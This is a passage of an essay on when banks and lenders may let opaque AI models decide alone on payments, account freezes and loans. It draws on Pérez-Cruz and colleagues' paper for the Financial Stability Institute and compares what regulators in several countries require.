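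In fraud detection, customers have more to gain from accuracy. In the earlier example, a bank wrongly flagged 4,995 of a million payments. If a more complex model caught the same amount of fraud with 20% fewer wrong flags, 999 more honest payments would go through unflagged, and their senders would not need an explanation.

A lender that wants to use an opaque model should measure the difference in performance between that model and an interpretable one on its own customers. The lender needs to train the best interpretable model it can, compare the two at the same approval rate on later loans, and count wrong refusals as well as defaults.

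### The Financial Stability Institute's compromise

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, though Pérez-Cruz and colleagues state that the views are their own. They neither want to ban opaque models from important decisions nor trust explanation methods to make them safe. The table lists the limits they find in these methods and applies each to a refused applicant:

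| Limit | What it could mean for the applicant |
|---|---|
| The explanation may not represent the model's actual decision | Her reasons are false |
| A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation | She corrects her income by £10 and receives new reasons |
| An explanation may not hold for a broader population | A pattern found in a sample of customers does not fit her |
| No universally accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete | The lender cannot prove that its list is right |
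| A misleading explanation can look plausible | She does not notice that it is wrong |

The paper suggests that supervisors could require several explanation methods, chosen for the different people who need explanations, because a single method may not be informative enough. Its outlook for language models is more pessimistic, partly because a bank may never learn what data the supplier trained them on.

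The paper then argues that strict explainability requirements have drawbacks. Nobody can conclusively attribute a deep network's output to particular combinations of inputs, so a strict reading of current guidelines could rule such networks out. The guidelines also require closer scrutiny of riskier models, and opacity can raise a model's risk rating, so the least explainable models face the strictest explainability requirements. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss commentary on banking law, calls this a regulatory paradox that could deprive banks of better tools for managing risk.

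Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would begin by requiring developers to justify a complex model against simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. A supervisor could then let a bank use a model that falls short of the explainability standard, but only if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" and does not fall far short. The supervisor should also consider how risky the use is. The safeguards they propose include:

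- frequent tests, including by third parties, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results;
- continuous monitoring of its outputs, with stronger data governance and human oversight;
- circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations;
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it shows flaws and could seriously harm customers or the bank.

They would be stricter where a bank uses a model to calculate its regulatory capital, the funds it must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain risks and exposures. They could also set a higher floor under the result to limit how far the model could reduce the bank's required capital.

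The proposal gives supervisors much discretion. It sets no numerical threshold for how much better a model must perform, and CDBF advises caution about the idea of an acceptable gap in explainability. A bank could show a large improvement by comparing its network with a badly built scorecard, so the supervisor would need to check the scorecard too.

The safeguards mainly protect the bank and its customers as a group. A stable model can refuse the same applicant for the same bad reason every time, and one mixed-up credit bureau file would not trigger a circuit breaker. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that guidelines should also cover simple explanations for customers and channels for complaints, and they expect higher standards for decisions that a firm must explain to outsiders. By those criteria, a loan refusal is a poor candidate for an exemption. Even with an exemption from a supervisor's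 guidelines, the lender would still have its duties under Regulation B or the GDPR.

### Testing, review, reversal and appeal

Other safeguards can replace a reason in some cases. A lender can learn from outcome testing that roughly 300 of its refusals were wrong, but usually not which 300. Human reviewers can find individual mistakes before a decision takes effect, but only if they do more than confirm the model's output.

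The clearest case where a customer may not need a reason is when she can quickly reverse the decision. If a cardholder can release a blocked payment by pressing "yes, this was me", she solves her problem without knowing what looked suspicious, because the bank only needs her to confirm that she made the payment.

An appeal is a weaker substitute if the customer has to show what went wrong. Vredenburgh observes that an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that an appeals process does not help people who do not know whether to use it. A lender could reduce this problem by offering a fresh review to anyone who asks, without requiring them to identify a mistake. If 20% of 30,000 refused applicants asked and each review took an hour, the reviews would take 6,000 hours, or the work of three to four full-time employees. To avoid repeating the same error, the reviewer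 would have to obtain current data and judge the application without relying on the old score.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, because the explanation would be unnecessary, impossible to obtain or a worse way of securing what matters. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

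In lending, the rarity of mixed-up credit files is a weak objection to giving reasons when reasons are easy to provide. A lender doesn't know which applicants' files the bureau has mixed up, so it can't write only to them, but it can show every refused applicant the data it used. Rarity would matter more if giving reasons meant adopting a much less accurate model, because many people would be judged less accurately to help a few.

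The claim that no other safeguard can replace giving reasons is therefore false for decisions that customers can easily reverse. It is most convincing when a decision has lasting effects, the mistake concerns something the customer knows, and nobody at the firm will look at the case again unless the customer can say what is wrong.

### When a model may decide alone

*The Right to Explanation* argues that the duty to explain does not apply when the stakes are low. When they are high, an institution that imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to may not use an opaque procedure that prevents people from learning how to meet its rules. One that distributes benefits such as jobs has more room to give general explanations. The article interprets US credit law as treating credit as an entitlement, since creditors must explain every adverse decision.

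A firm deciding whether to let a model that cannot give reasons act alone on payments and loans should consider the stakes, whether it can undo a mistake before it does lasting harm, and whether a human has time to act. A criminal can empty an account while a case waits in a queue, so a bank may have to stop a transfer first and investigate afterwards. That urgency justifies a short hold, but it is little help in deciding what the bank should do once the money is safe.

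Letting an opaque model approve alone is easier to justify than letting it refuse alone, because customers rarely need to know why a lender approved them. Approvals can still do harm, for example when a lender grants a loan the borrower cannot afford or a bank releases a payment to a fraudster. And if a lender automates only its approvals, its staff will see only the applications the model did not approve, and they may come to treat the referral itself as a reason to refuse.

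These considerations give different answers in three invented cases:

| | Payment held until confirmed | Account frozen for weeks | Declined mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Usually low | High: wages, rent and bills | High: a home |
| Reversibility | Within minutes | Access can return, but missed rent may have consequences | Poor if another buyer takes the house |
| Need for speed | Seconds | Seconds at first, little afterwards | Little |
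| May an opaque model decide alone? | Yes, if confirmation works | Only for the first hours | No |

When a bank holds a payment, its main duty is to make confirmation reliable. Suppose 5% of the 4,995 honest customers in the fraud example cannot confirm, perhaps because they are abroad without a phone signal. For those customers, about 250 people, the hold is effectively a refusal, so the bank should let them reach an employee who can release the payment. The bank should also treat some payments differently, because a large transfer for a house purchase may be due within the hour, and a customer deceived by a fraudster may confirm a payment that the bank ought to stop.

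A model may freeze an account but should not be able to prolong the freeze. Suppose a bank freezes 100 accounts and, as with the flagged payments, only 14 of them involve fraud. The 86 honest customers would lose a total of 86 days of access if an employee cleared them after one day, and 1,806 days if the freezes lasted three weeks. An employee should decide whether to continue each freeze and, where the law allows, tell the customer which transactions caused it. If a rule against tipping off prevents that, the customer can do little to help herself, so a second employee or an outside body should check the case.

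A mortgage lender has plenty of time for human judgement because buying a house takes weeks. It could let an opaque model approve the clearest cases and send the others to underwriters, who would each have to reach their own decision and record their reasons. It could also let an interpretable model refuse applicants alone, provided that they received usable reasons and a fresh review on request. Human involvement is not necessary in itself, since an underwriter who copied the opaque model's verdict would leave the applicant no better off.

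If ten lenders rely on the same faulty bureau record, an applicant may receive ten refusals without learning why. This weakens the argument some would make that a declined mortgage matters less when other lenders are available. It also weakens Vredenburgh's related point that people have less need for personal explanations if a society's banks use a variety of scoring models.

### Where regulators and banks draw the line

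Regulators rarely forbid a bank to use a model just because it is opaque. The GDPR restricts decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects. US credit law permits fully automated refusals but requires specific, accurate reasons, whether a model or an underwriter makes the decision.

The guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed varies in strictness. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a firm must not consider a supplier's model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Japan's Financial Services Agency is more lenient and accepts that a firm may have to validate such a model with the best information available. Singapore's monetary authority expects customers to have ways to inquire about, appeal and request reviews of AI-driven decisions that affect them. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, looked more closely at explainability where firms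 had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors comes closest to recommending the conditions above. In 2025 it suggested that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. If an insurer cannot be confident enough in a system in new or unexpected situations, it should make sure the system fails safely or passes the case to a human. A bank could likewise send an applicant to an underwriter if her record looks unlike any in the training data.

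AI agents fit less easily into this guidance because they take several steps and can act on what they find. Few UK firms give them broad autonomy. The 2026 US guidance on model risk excludes them, but a US lender must still give reasons if an agent refuses a loan. Many agents run on language models, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think the limited explainability of these models may confine them to low-risk activities.

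An agent can also turn a series of minor steps into a serious decision. Suppose a bank has an agent investigate a fraud alert. The agent searches the customer's payments, mistakes a transfer between her own accounts for a payment to a stranger, freezes both accounts and drafts a report for an employee. If the employee reads only the report, he may confirm the freeze because the report repeats the mistake. He needs the original records, and the bank needs a log of what the agent looked at before each step, since the agent might investigate differently if run again.

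Under the conditions above, the bank could let the agent collect documents and hold a payment briefly, but an employee should decide whether to keep an account frozen or refuse a mortgage. The bank could also add one of the circuit breakers that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose. If the agent normally froze about 40 accounts a day, the bank could stop it automatically at 80 and have staff examine the cases. This would limit how many people a sudden fault could harm, but it would not detect an agent that wrongly froze five accounts every day.
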